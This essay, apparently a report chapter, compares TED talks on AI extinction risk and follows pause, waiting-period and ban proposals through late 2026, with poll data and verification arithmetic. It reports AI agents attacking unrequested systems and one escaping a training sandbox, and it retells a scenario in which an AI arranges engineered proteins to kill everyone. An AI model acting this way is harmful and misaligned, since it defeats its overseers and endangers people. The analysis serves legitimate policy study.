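In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little even if every company had agreed to it. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception. He compared pausing to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, though it comes from the head of a company that would have had to stop. It does not apply to the letter's other purpose of letting governments catch up, because a legislature can set up a regulator before the dangerous models exist.

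### What had become of the remedies by late 2026

In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement that came closer to the ban Yudkowsky wanted. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as signed the pause letter.

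The statement would ban superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to ban large training runs, which an inspector could recognise by the number of chips they use. Nobody can be certain before a training run whether it will produce superintelligence, so a company could train ever more powerful models and say that it expected something less. The statement also leaves open who would enforce the ban, while Yudkowsky told his audience that the coalition must be willing to destroy a data centre.

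Tegmark thinks a ban is realistic because people have given up profitable technologies before. He told The World that human cloning could have made someone a lot of money, but scientists and the public rejected it in the 1970s and it eventually became illegal. The example is good evidence that profit does not make a technology inevitable. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because clones take about 20 years to grow up and no government fears losing a war to a country that has them.

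Governments have spent far less on AI safety than Harris's comparison with the Manhattan Project implied. The project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money. Britain's latest budget provided another £500 million for measures that include testing advanced AI but also protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

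Britain is also trying to bring about an international agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has four aims:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
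- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

This list includes parts of the proposal for an international agency that Marcus made at TED, especially the independent checks. But the compact is still a plan for negotiations, and its aims include neither a new agency nor a ban. Yudkowsky wanted governments to go further than expert checks and stop the largest training runs.

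AI companies have begun to propose limits too. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of progress, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

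In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would make a company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, points out a more far-reaching proposal that got less attention. It would let the government block a training run inside a company, even if the company had no plans to release the model. Tegmark made a similar request in 2023, when he asked senators to refuse licences to develop superintelligence.

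Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to another of Parekh's newsletters.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want labs to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They also disclose that an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and that OpenAI responded in September by temporarily halting work on its strongest models, including both training and tests.

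These interruptions are the closest companies have come to the pause Tegmark wanted, but they are small. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a quarter of the length the pause letter asked of every lab. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a voluntary wait of 14 days almost worthless. He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of models. If the company waits 14 days each time, and no progress happens while it waits, the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, which makes the legal proposal considerably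 stronger. Yudkowsky had already told TED that six months would be far too short.

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop immediately, whatever its rivals do. At TED, Yudkowsky asked instead for a ban that would bind everybody. If one company stops alone, the danger from the others remains, although its example might persuade some of them.

Other critics ask who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that the industry should not police itself, and that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this by giving the decision to a public agency, but OpenAI's plan does not. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs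 respected it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

Amodei's plan may not become law either. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of the new members want strict rules. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that their bills would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

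The United States and China have done less than the companies propose. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this, but he also wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. A hotline may help governments contain an accident, but Yudkowsky expected the accident he warned about to kill everyone.

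### Whether rivals could check and enforce a limit

Yudkowsky, Amodei and Altman all want limits that apply to competitors, so their proposals depend on whether one company or country could detect cheating by another.

Tegmark argued for optimism in his interview with Albergotti. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large training run needs a huge building full of them and megawatts of electricity. Satellites can detect such a building, and governments can require chip makers to check who their big customers are. Arms control offers some support for this view. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites to verify compliance.

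A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. This matters less for Yudkowsky's ban, under which any large data centre without monitors would be a violation. Amodei's waiting period is a milder limit that rivals would accept more easily, but it would be harder for them to check, because it concerns what a company does with a model on its own computers, and only somebody inside could see that. He therefore wants each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as banks sometimes have supervisors working in their offices. Anthropic has begun to do this. China and the United States seem much less likely to admit each other's evaluators to their leading labs, and Amodei himself warns that checking authoritarian states would be difficult.

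Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers to block models that pass a threshold of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh explains that this approach rewards companies for making models safer. But outsiders would find it harder to check than a limit on computing power, because they can count chips more easily than they can measure ability.

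Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests measuring it by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this score, called the loss. A lower loss means better predictions:

average probability given to the correct next piece of text = e^(−loss)

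GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of 37%, assuming the standard natural logarithms. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. A limit could therefore be a loss that no lab may go below until it can monitor its models well enough.

But each lab measures the loss on its own private code, so 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also showed that the loss doesn't reflect later training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's ability index. A lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by rewarding them for successful answers. Kaplan warned that this might be more dangerous, and he too wanted evaluators inside the labs.

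Tegmark gave the best argument against relying on limits on hardware when Albergotti asked about smaller and more efficient models. The human brain can do many things that GPT-4 could not, yet it uses only about 20 watts, so one megawatt could power 50,000 brains. Tegmark concluded that today's AI needs so much hardware only because its software is so poor, and he compared small, powerful models to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. If he is right, inspectors could one day be looking for something more like a biology laboratory than a missile site. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Limits on chips may therefore work for a while and then fail, but the delay could still be useful if people used it for safety research.

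Inspection matters less if nobody wants to cheat. Suppose a government expects to gain G if it breaks an agreement and gets away with it, and to lose P if others catch it, which happens with probability q. Cheating pays on average if:

(1 − q)G > qP, or q < G / (G + P)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a detection rate above 50% is enough to deter the government. If the government believes that a superintelligence would let it dominate the world, and values that at 99 times the penalty, the rate has to be above 99%. But if it believes that the superintelligence would kill everybody, the gain is negative, and the government has no reason to cheat even if there is no chance of detection.

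Tegmark thinks governments will come to see the danger in this last way. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party is terrified that a Chinese company will build a superintelligence and overthrow the Party, and that China has cracked down on its technology companies harder than America has. This is good evidence that China could restrain private companies, but not that the government would restrain itself. A government that feared a company's superintelligence might still want its own if it thought it could control it. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. A Chinese official with the same worry about the United States would have a reason to break any agreement that inspectors could not enforce.

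## Did speakers have to convince the audience that the risk was real?

Bostrom began his 2015 talk by admitting that some people found his subject "science fiction-y, far out there, crazy". In his 2023 talk, Yudkowsky said with hardly any argument that companies would at some point build something smarter than humanity. By then a speaker could treat the possibility of superintelligence as familiar, but the audience still needed some persuading that it was dangerous.

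### How much of each talk went on persuasion

The table uses the timestamps in TED's subtitles to measure how long the earlier speakers spent on persuasion. Passages count if they argue that machines could become much more intelligent than people, argue that the prospect deserves serious attention, or reply to people who dismiss the subject. The last column adds passages that explain how such a machine would do harm. Both figures exclude proposals for what to do, as well as Anderson's questions.

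| Speaker | Length of speech | Arguing that superintelligence is possible or deserves attention | The same, plus how it would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | 16:12 | 8:29 (52%) | 13:14 (82%) |
| Harris, 2016 | 14:07 | 10:34 (75%) | 13:27 (95%) |
| Russell, 2017 | 15:25 | 3:02 (20%) | 5:39 (37%) |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | About 5:40 | About 0:18 (5%) | More than half |

In Amara's transcript, Bostrom spent his first eight and a half minutes making one continuous case that the risk was real, ending when he asked what a superintelligence would prefer. Harris returned to persuading his audience several times. About four minutes in, he told them, "I suspect this seems far-fetched to many of you," and he spent the next four minutes on his three assumptions and the speed of machines. Later he spent another three minutes answering people who say there is no need to worry, compared with about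 20 seconds on his recommendations.

Where a passage begins and ends is partly a matter of judgement. Leaving out Harris's opening minute and a half, which is about why people fail to feel afraid, would lower his share from 75% to 64%, which would still be the highest.

Yudkowsky's figure is an estimate because *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* has no timestamps. He uses only three sentences, 45 words in all, to say that a machine smarter than humanity is coming and how soon, and he doesn't defend the claim in them. At 150 words a minute, those sentences would take 18 seconds.

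Russell's share in 2017 is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Harris's, so the table does not show a sharp change after ChatGPT's release. Russell had a design to present, and he needed only a few seconds to argue that progress was fast because he could start with Lee Sedol's defeat. Yudkowsky had only six minutes, so he would have had to leave something out in any year.

Tegmark did much more persuading than Yudkowsky, although his audience had chosen to attend a conference on AI. He began by describing how far AI had come. Robots that had once moved clumsily could now dance, and the image generator Midjourney produced a far better picture than it had a year earlier from the same prompt. He showed a deepfake of Tom Cruise. For those who doubted that language models understand anything, he reported that researchers had found a literal map of the world inside Meta's Llama-2 model. He presented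 his own plan only after all this and a series of warnings from other people.

In 2015 Bostrom had no impressive general-purpose machine to show, so he compared neurons with transistors to argue that powerful machines were physically possible. Tegmark could show progress on a screen, including a dancing robot. This made AGI seem more plausible, but it was not evidence that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

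All the speakers who described an attack also had to dispel the image of a robot army. Bostrom complained that it appeared with every newspaper article about the future of AI, Harris called it a caricature of "armies of malicious robots", and Yudkowsky was still ruling it out in 2023. Films had made AI risk familiar long before ChatGPT did, but in a form the speakers thought misleading.

### Who had to prove what

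Harris put the burden of proof on people who doubted that superintelligence was coming, saying they "must find something wrong" with one of his three assumptions. In 2023, Yudkowsky instead put the burden on people who expected superintelligence to arrive and go well. He said there was "no standard scientific consensus for how things will go well".

Harris's challenge is not quite fair, because a doubter could accept all three assumptions and still expect progress to level off below superintelligence.

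Yudkowsky's demand that companies show a superintelligence will be safe before they build it is reasonable. Engineers have to show that a bridge will stand before they open it, and nobody expects drivers to prove that it will fall. The lack of consensus that things will go well is a good reason to stop the companies until they can show this, but it doesn't mean there is a consensus that things will go badly.

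Bostrom had already used this argument about control. He explained that a superintelligence could anticipate threats and plan around them, and concluded that "we should not be confident that we have this under control". It took him almost 12 minutes to get there. Yudkowsky, whose whole talk was about half that long, started from roughly the same conclusion.

### From Turing to the chief executives

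The earlier speakers mostly cited scientists, several of them long dead. Harris credited the phrase "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. Russell used two quotations to show that the fear of AI was neither new nor limited to Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had recently watched an early learning program play checkers better than the man who wrote it, warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

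These quotations are good evidence that the worry is not a fashion. They are weaker evidence that it is correct, because neither man had seen anything like the machines he was writing about. Turing's sentence is also milder than the fear Russell used it to illustrate, since people can feel humbled without being in danger.

Bostrom cited living experts, but they were anonymous and he cited them only on when human-level AI might arrive. His survey made the subject look respectable, but the audience did not learn from it whether those experts were afraid.

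Tegmark quoted Turing too, who made the stronger prediction that machines would take control by default. He then cited two people who were building AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that the outcome could be "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% to 25%. Even a listener who dismissed philosophers would have had trouble claiming that these two men knew nothing about AI. No speaker from 2015 to 2017 had comparable statements to cite.

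Companies rarely announce that their product may kill everybody, but these warnings may go against the speakers' own interests less than they appear to. In 2025 Tegmark told The World that he had known all of these chief executives for years, and that in private they usually called superintelligence more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". Someone who reasons this way can treat the danger as a reason to build the machine, even if their warnings are sincere. Amodei's range is also a personal judgement, and there are no past superintelligences to check it against.

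### The statement of May 2023

Between Yudkowsky's talk and Tegmark's, the executives signed a public warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, six weeks after Yudkowsky spoke. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

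More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, the organisers' announcement, says that executives from Microsoft and Google signed but nobody from Meta's leadership did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

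The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise. They thought many experts took the risk of extinction seriously but found it hard to say so, and that a public list of signatories would let each of them see how many others agreed. The pause letter, published two months earlier, had a similar aim, but it included a call for companies to stop part of their work. The new statement made no specific demands, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue training larger models.

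DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the statement did not describe the risks or how severe the signatories thought they were. Someone could have signed it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. DW also recalled that Altman, who had often called for regulation, had recently threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, but had then partly withdrawn the threat.

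The statement is therefore good evidence that leading people in the field considered extinction possible. It is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was, and weaker evidence of what they would give up to prevent it. For a TED speaker, though, the useful point was that they considered it possible. In April, Yudkowsky had to rely mostly on his own word, but by October Tegmark could tell his audience that the chief executives of AI companies and officials of the European Union were both warning about extinction.

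### How the 2023 audience responded

Axios reported that in a show of hands at TED2023, most people said AI excited them and most also said it scared them. People can feel both at once, and Brockman said OpenAI did. The company heard from excited people and from concerned people, he said, and "Honestly that's how we feel."

A second, smaller poll points the other way. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, the writer Tim Leberecht (2023) described a private dinner about AI held the day after Yudkowsky's talk. The host asked the 150 or so guests to raise a hand if they were "only concerned", and one did. When he asked who was "only excited", half the room responded. The other 74 or so presumably felt both or did not vote.

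If most of the main audience was scared, fewer than half can have been only excited. The dinner guests were apparently more cheerful, even though many of them had probably just heard Yudkowsky predict that AI would kill them. They may have been a different sort of crowd, since people who work in the AI industry or invest in it are more likely to be invited to a private dinner on the subject. People may also hesitate to be the only one in a room raising a hand. Leberecht, who was sitting beside the one person who did raise a hand, joked that he was now only concerned too.

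Neither poll was about superintelligence. Someone who is scared of AI may be thinking of forged videos or a lost job, so we can't infer from even the larger show of hands how many people in the hall thought machines might end human life.

Leberecht remembered "astonished faces" among the 1,800 attendees, many of them staunch optimists about technology, when Yudkowsky said that everyone was going to die. An audience that already accepted the claim would not have been astonished. Leberecht himself came away more worried, partly because he found the AI developers on stage unconvincing and their concern casual.

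Viewers of the film reported uncomfortable laughter during Yudkowsky's talk and a standing ovation after it. It is unclear why people laughed. One viewer thought the laughter came at points where an ordinary TED talk would have had a joke, and that Yudkowsky, with no time to rehearse, had not paused for it. Another thought people were laughing to reassure themselves. The earlier transcripts mark laughter three times for Bostrom, seven for Harris and 14 for Russell, nearly always after an obvious joke. Harris had predicted the uncomfortable kind of laughter when he complained that people find death by science fiction fun.

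The ovation is not much clearer evidence that the audience believed they would die. People stand up for a speaker who seems brave or sincere, whatever the subject. One admirer of the talk thought the audience had responded to Yudkowsky's raw emotion and to the fact that he was not trying to impress them.

Several people who shared his fears thought he had assumed too much. One argued that he was so used to listeners who knew his arguments that he skipped steps newcomers would need, such as why an AI would want resources. Another said they would not show the film to anyone new to the subject. He had some reason to leave out a detailed story of disaster, since such a story encourages the audience to look for flaws in it and ignore the general point. But he also left out the general reasons for thinking the risk was real.

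Anderson's questions support the critics. In 2017 he asked Russell how a robot's uncertainty would survive once it was superintelligent, and whether a single hardwired law would do. He had followed the argument and was testing the solution. In 2023 he asked Yudkowsky how an AI could get out of the internet and why it would want to harm anyone, which are questions about whether there is a problem. Bostrom had spent four minutes and 45 seconds on the same two points, from the smiling faces to the employee who gives her account details to a caller claiming to be from the IT department. Yudkowsky had left them out of his talk, and his exchange with Anderson, which in effect made up for the omission, lasted almost exactly as long.

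Anderson may have already known the answers, since a host asks questions on behalf of viewers, but he judged that TED's audience in 2023 needed to hear them.

### What the public believed

Polls give a better idea of how American opinion changed between the two periods. Monmouth University asked people in 2015 and again in 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The first poll came out in April 2015, the month TED published Bostrom's talk.

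| Americans who | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard "a lot" about it | 12% | 35% |
| Were at least somewhat worried about human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Were not worried | 55% | 44% |

The figures for worry come from Monmouth University (2023), and those for awareness are derived from the increases in NBC News' *Poll*. Harris had judged his listeners fairly well, if they were like the public. A poll that Monmouth University published in 2015, a year before he spoke, found that most Americans were not worried, with 28% "not too" worried and 27% not worried at all. By 2023 the share who were not worried at all had fallen to 16%, while the share who were "not too" worried was still 28%.

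Monmouth's 2015 announcement included the reassurance that Harris complained about. Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, advised worried people to remember that there was still "a huge gap between what machines can do and human-level intelligence". This was true in 2015, but it did not address how long people would need to make machines with human-level intelligence safe.

The 2023 talks cannot have caused the rise in worry. AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a list of such polls, dates Monmouth's second poll to 30 January 2023, before GPT-4, the pause letter and TED2023. Monmouth polled 805 people by phone, giving a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the 11-point rise is unlikely to be chance. Sixty percent of them had already heard of ChatGPT or something similar.

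It is less clear that people had become easier to persuade. In 2015 there were 44 worried people for every 70 who had heard of AI, or 63%. In 2023 there were 55 for every 91, or 60%. The comparison is rough because Monmouth asked everyone whether they were worried, including people who had not heard of AI before the interview. But the figures are consistent with AI becoming better known while about the same proportion of those who knew of it were worried.

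Opinions about AI's everyday effects hardly changed over the same eight years. In 2023, 73% of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and 56% thought they would lower the quality of life. Monmouth found basically the same in 2015. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was 41% in 2023, close to the 39% that a firm called Cambridge Reports found in 1987. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 20% to 9% between those two years.

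HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports a larger Reuters poll, from after the pause letter, in which 61% of 4,415 American adults thought AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The 61% does not establish a further rise from Monmouth's 55%, because "risks to humanity" can mean much less than extinction, and a person can believe in a risk without worrying about it.

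Polls measure whether people have heard of AI and whether they believe it could end human life, but not whether they do anything about it, which is much rarer. If 55% of the roughly 260 million American adults are worried, about 143 million people are. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has only about one signatory for every thousand worried Americans, even counting signatories from the whole world. Most of those Americans have probably never seen the statement, and some may act in other ways, such as voting. But a signature is also weak evidence of action, because signing takes a minute and the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement kept building AI.

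## Did the speakers change, or only who was invited?

Tegmark comes closest to belonging to both groups of speakers, because he also spoke about AI at TED's main conference in April 2018, a year after Russell and more than four years before ChatGPT. Comparing his two talks is the best available test of why the groups differ. Four explanations are plausible, and we would expect different evidence under each.

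| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| AI advanced | Speakers of every outlook expect AGI sooner and point to new systems as the reason |
| Individuals changed their minds | The same person gives different forecasts or advice before and after |
| TED invited different people | The 2023 speakers already held their views by 2017, and the earlier speakers never came to share them |
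| Formats and audiences differed | The same person tells different audiences different things in the same year |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A speaker may change their mind because AI has advanced, and TED may invite an alarmed speaker because its audience has just started using ChatGPT.

### Tegmark in 2015, 2018 and 2023

Tegmark was worried about AI well before he spoke about it at TED. In an October 2015 interview with Scientific American, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he compared AI to nuclear weapons in 1925, when they were only an idea. He said the machines people feared "might exist in 20 years or 50 years or 100 years", and that people should think about them now because they might arrive within a lifetime. He illustrated the danger with King Midas and an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric plant, much as Bostrom and Harris did at TED. He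 also said that whoever built the first superhuman AI would gain enormous power without anyone having voted for them.

Tegmark's 2018 talk was more cheerful. In Amara's transcript, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he compared AI to a rocket and spent between four and a half and five minutes each on its power, its steering and its destination. To explain its power, he showed a landscape where the height of the ground represented how hard each task was for AI, and a rising sea represented what AI could already do. AGI would arrive when the water covered everything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought this was hundreds of years away, but Tegmark said that most AI researchers in recent surveys expected it within decades.

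Tegmark argued that people could no longer rely on learning from their mistakes when steering technology. They had invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, but they should get AGI right the first time "because that might be the only time we'll get". Yudkowsky made the same point the centre of his talk five years later. Tegmark's example to follow was NASA, which had worked through everything that could go wrong before it launched Apollo 11. He asked for much more safety research, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and a fairer division of the wealth that AI would create, but he did not ask any AI company to slow down.

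Tegmark then asked what kind of future people should steer towards, which he said almost nobody discussed, "not even here at TED". Some of his colleagues wanted to keep a superintelligence under human control, like "an enslaved god". Others were content for AIs to replace humanity if they were worthy descendants. Tegmark preferred what Yudkowsky had called "friendly AI", a superintelligence that is free but shares human values. He said it could end disease and poverty and let people choose what sort of society to live in. He mentioned only briefly, and with a "maybe", that bumbling into AGI unprepared could lead to human extinction.

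In October 2023, Tegmark began by recalling this talk and admitting that events had gone even worse than he had warned. AI had advanced very quickly, and governments had not meaningfully regulated the companies. He used the landscape of tasks again to show how much AI had progressed since the earlier talk.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI might come | Within decades, according to most AI researchers | Perhaps within a few years, according to recent estimates |
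| Superintelligence | "Awesome" if its values match ours | People should pause the race to build it |
| Main proposal | More safety research and agreement on a good future | AI tools that come with a proof of safety |
| Occasion | General conference, 17 minutes | AI conference, about 10 minutes |

Tegmark's basic account of the danger did not change. In 2018 he had already said that the threat from AGI was competence rather than malice, and that people had driven the West African black rhino to extinction without hating rhinos. He did change his mind about how long people might have and whether companies should carry on in the meantime, and he gave the speed of AI's progress as a reason. His case therefore supports two of the explanations, that AI advanced and that he changed his advice because of it.

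The occasion also changed, which makes the test less reliable. He had seven fewer minutes, so he may have dropped the question about the future to save time. But a shorter slot doesn't explain why he said his earlier warning had been too mild. His call to slow down also predated the AI conference, since his institute had published the pause letter in March. He had also discussed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulators, five months before ChatGPT appeared, in an interview by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*.

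Tegmark also changed his account of what people would lose by waiting. In 2018 he called low technology "suicide from a cosmic perspective", because an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity if its technology never advanced much further. In his statement to US senators in October 2023, he wrote that the current generation of AI could provide nearly all the benefits anyone had conceived, with several decades of accelerating growth. The two claims are compatible, since large asteroids strike so rarely that waiting several decades would add little risk. But a listener would have left the 2018 talk wanting superintelligence, and might have read the 2023 statement as a reason to do without it.

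Tegmark has since gone further and argued for the ban on superintelligence that his institute proposed in October 2025. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), a machine-written account of a talk he gave in Lisbon, reports his claim that 95% of Americans prefer AI tools that solve problems to a superintelligence that could make people obsolete. In 2018 he told TED that most respondents to a poll he and his colleagues ran wanted superintelligence. The difference suggests that Tegmark's emphasis changed. It is weak evidence that the public reversed its view, because hardly anyone would choose to become obsolete.

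### Yudkowsky before his talk

Yudkowsky's fears, unlike Tegmark's timeline, owed little to the events of 2022 and 2023. In October 2017, six months after Russell's talk, Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that people would never get a clear signal that AGI was near, so they should not wait for one before starting work. That year he also made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

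The bet shows that he took an early date seriously, but not that he thought it likely. Doubling $100 over 13 years amounts to about 5.5% interest a year (1.055^13 ≈ 2), so somebody who expected to survive might accept those terms as an ordinary loan.

Yudkowsky had published *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that he later recommended reading when he spoke at TED, in June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT was released. Early in 2023 he said that ChatGPT posed no danger of this kind because it was not smart enough. He thought the big leap had come with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that ChatGPT was a commercial version of it. He hoped progress would now stall for ten years but did not expect it to. If TED had invited him in 2017, he would probably have been nearly as alarmed, but he could not have pointed to a machine the audience had used.

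Yudkowsky's remedy did change, partly because he changed his mind about the public. He told TED in 2023 that he had no realistic plan, which was why he had "spent the last two decades trying and failing to end up anywhere but here", according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. For most of that time he had worked on the technical problem of alignment. Less than three weeks before TED2023 opened, he called in Time magazine for a moratorium on further large training runs, and at TED he proposed a ban. He had assumed that a moratorium had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. He still thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but decided it would be foolish not even to say what ought to be done.

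The short slot seems to have made him leave out steps in his argument without making him more or less pessimistic. In a long interview a few weeks earlier, he had described a disaster step by step: an AI pays somebody to mix proteins that arrive by post, the proteins build microscopic machines that multiply in the open air, and a few days later everybody on Earth dies in the same second. In his prepared TED talk, he reached the same conclusion but said only that a smarter entity would find a quick and reliable way to kill people.

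Tegmark adapted both his arguments and his requests to his audience. Within a week of asking TED's audience for machine-checked proofs, he asked senators for licences and audits, which a legislature could more easily require. This kind of tailoring may explain some of the difference between any two talks.

### Russell, Harris and Bostrom after their talks

If TED had invited the earlier speakers back in 2023, Russell would have given the most different talk. In 2017 he ruled out stopping AI research and addressed his proposal mainly to other researchers. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, and that September he told an audience at the CogX Festival in London that governments had to act so that unsafe AI could never "cause havoc on our species". Fortune (2023) reports that he asked the audience whether they would board a plane nobody had tested, and said even sandwiches were much more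 regulated than AI. He blamed decades of lobbying by technology companies, which had told governments that regulation stifles innovation.

Russell changed whom he asked to act, but he did not reverse his position. Someone can want AI research to continue while supporting a temporary halt to the largest training runs, and Russell went on publishing work on machines designed to act under uncertainty about what people want. If he had spoken in both 2017 and 2023, the comparison between those years would have included less about extinction and more about inspectors.

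Sam Harris kept returning to the subject on his podcast. He interviewed Yudkowsky in February 2018 and devoted an episode to AI in March 2023, with Russell and Marcus as guests. The episodes show that his interest lasted, but his choice of guests is weak evidence of his own opinion. He also had little to retract, because he had neither predicted a date nor proposed a remedy in his TED talk.

Bostrom's views changed on both the timing of AGI and its risk. In 2015 he told TED that nobody knew when machines would reach the human level. By September 2025 he thought the world was on track for AGI. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying, "It's all happening now." In 2019 he had called AI a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, but a few months after the 2025 interview he published a paper arguing for accepting a large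 risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. His simplest model supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Suppose launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody at once. It still raises life expectancy if:

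(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the launch would be worthwhile only if the risk was below about 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is steadily lowering the risk. Everyone who dies during the wait misses the benefit. Suppose one person in 40 dies each year and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. With a risk of 50%, launching now gives an average of 700 years of life. Waiting a year gives about 752, because the risk falls to 45%, so it is better to wait. With a risk of 5%, launching now gives 1,330 years and waiting a year gives about 1,305. In Bostrom's more detailed tables, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is much longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly, and in the most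 extreme case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

This part of Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of a short delay because it assumes a constant chance of death. With a life expectancy of 40 years, that means one person in 40 dies every year. The real rate is roughly one in 130, based on 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, because most people alive now are not yet old. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, launching and waiting are almost equal under his death rate, at about 1,120 years each. With the real death rate, waiting gives about 1,140.

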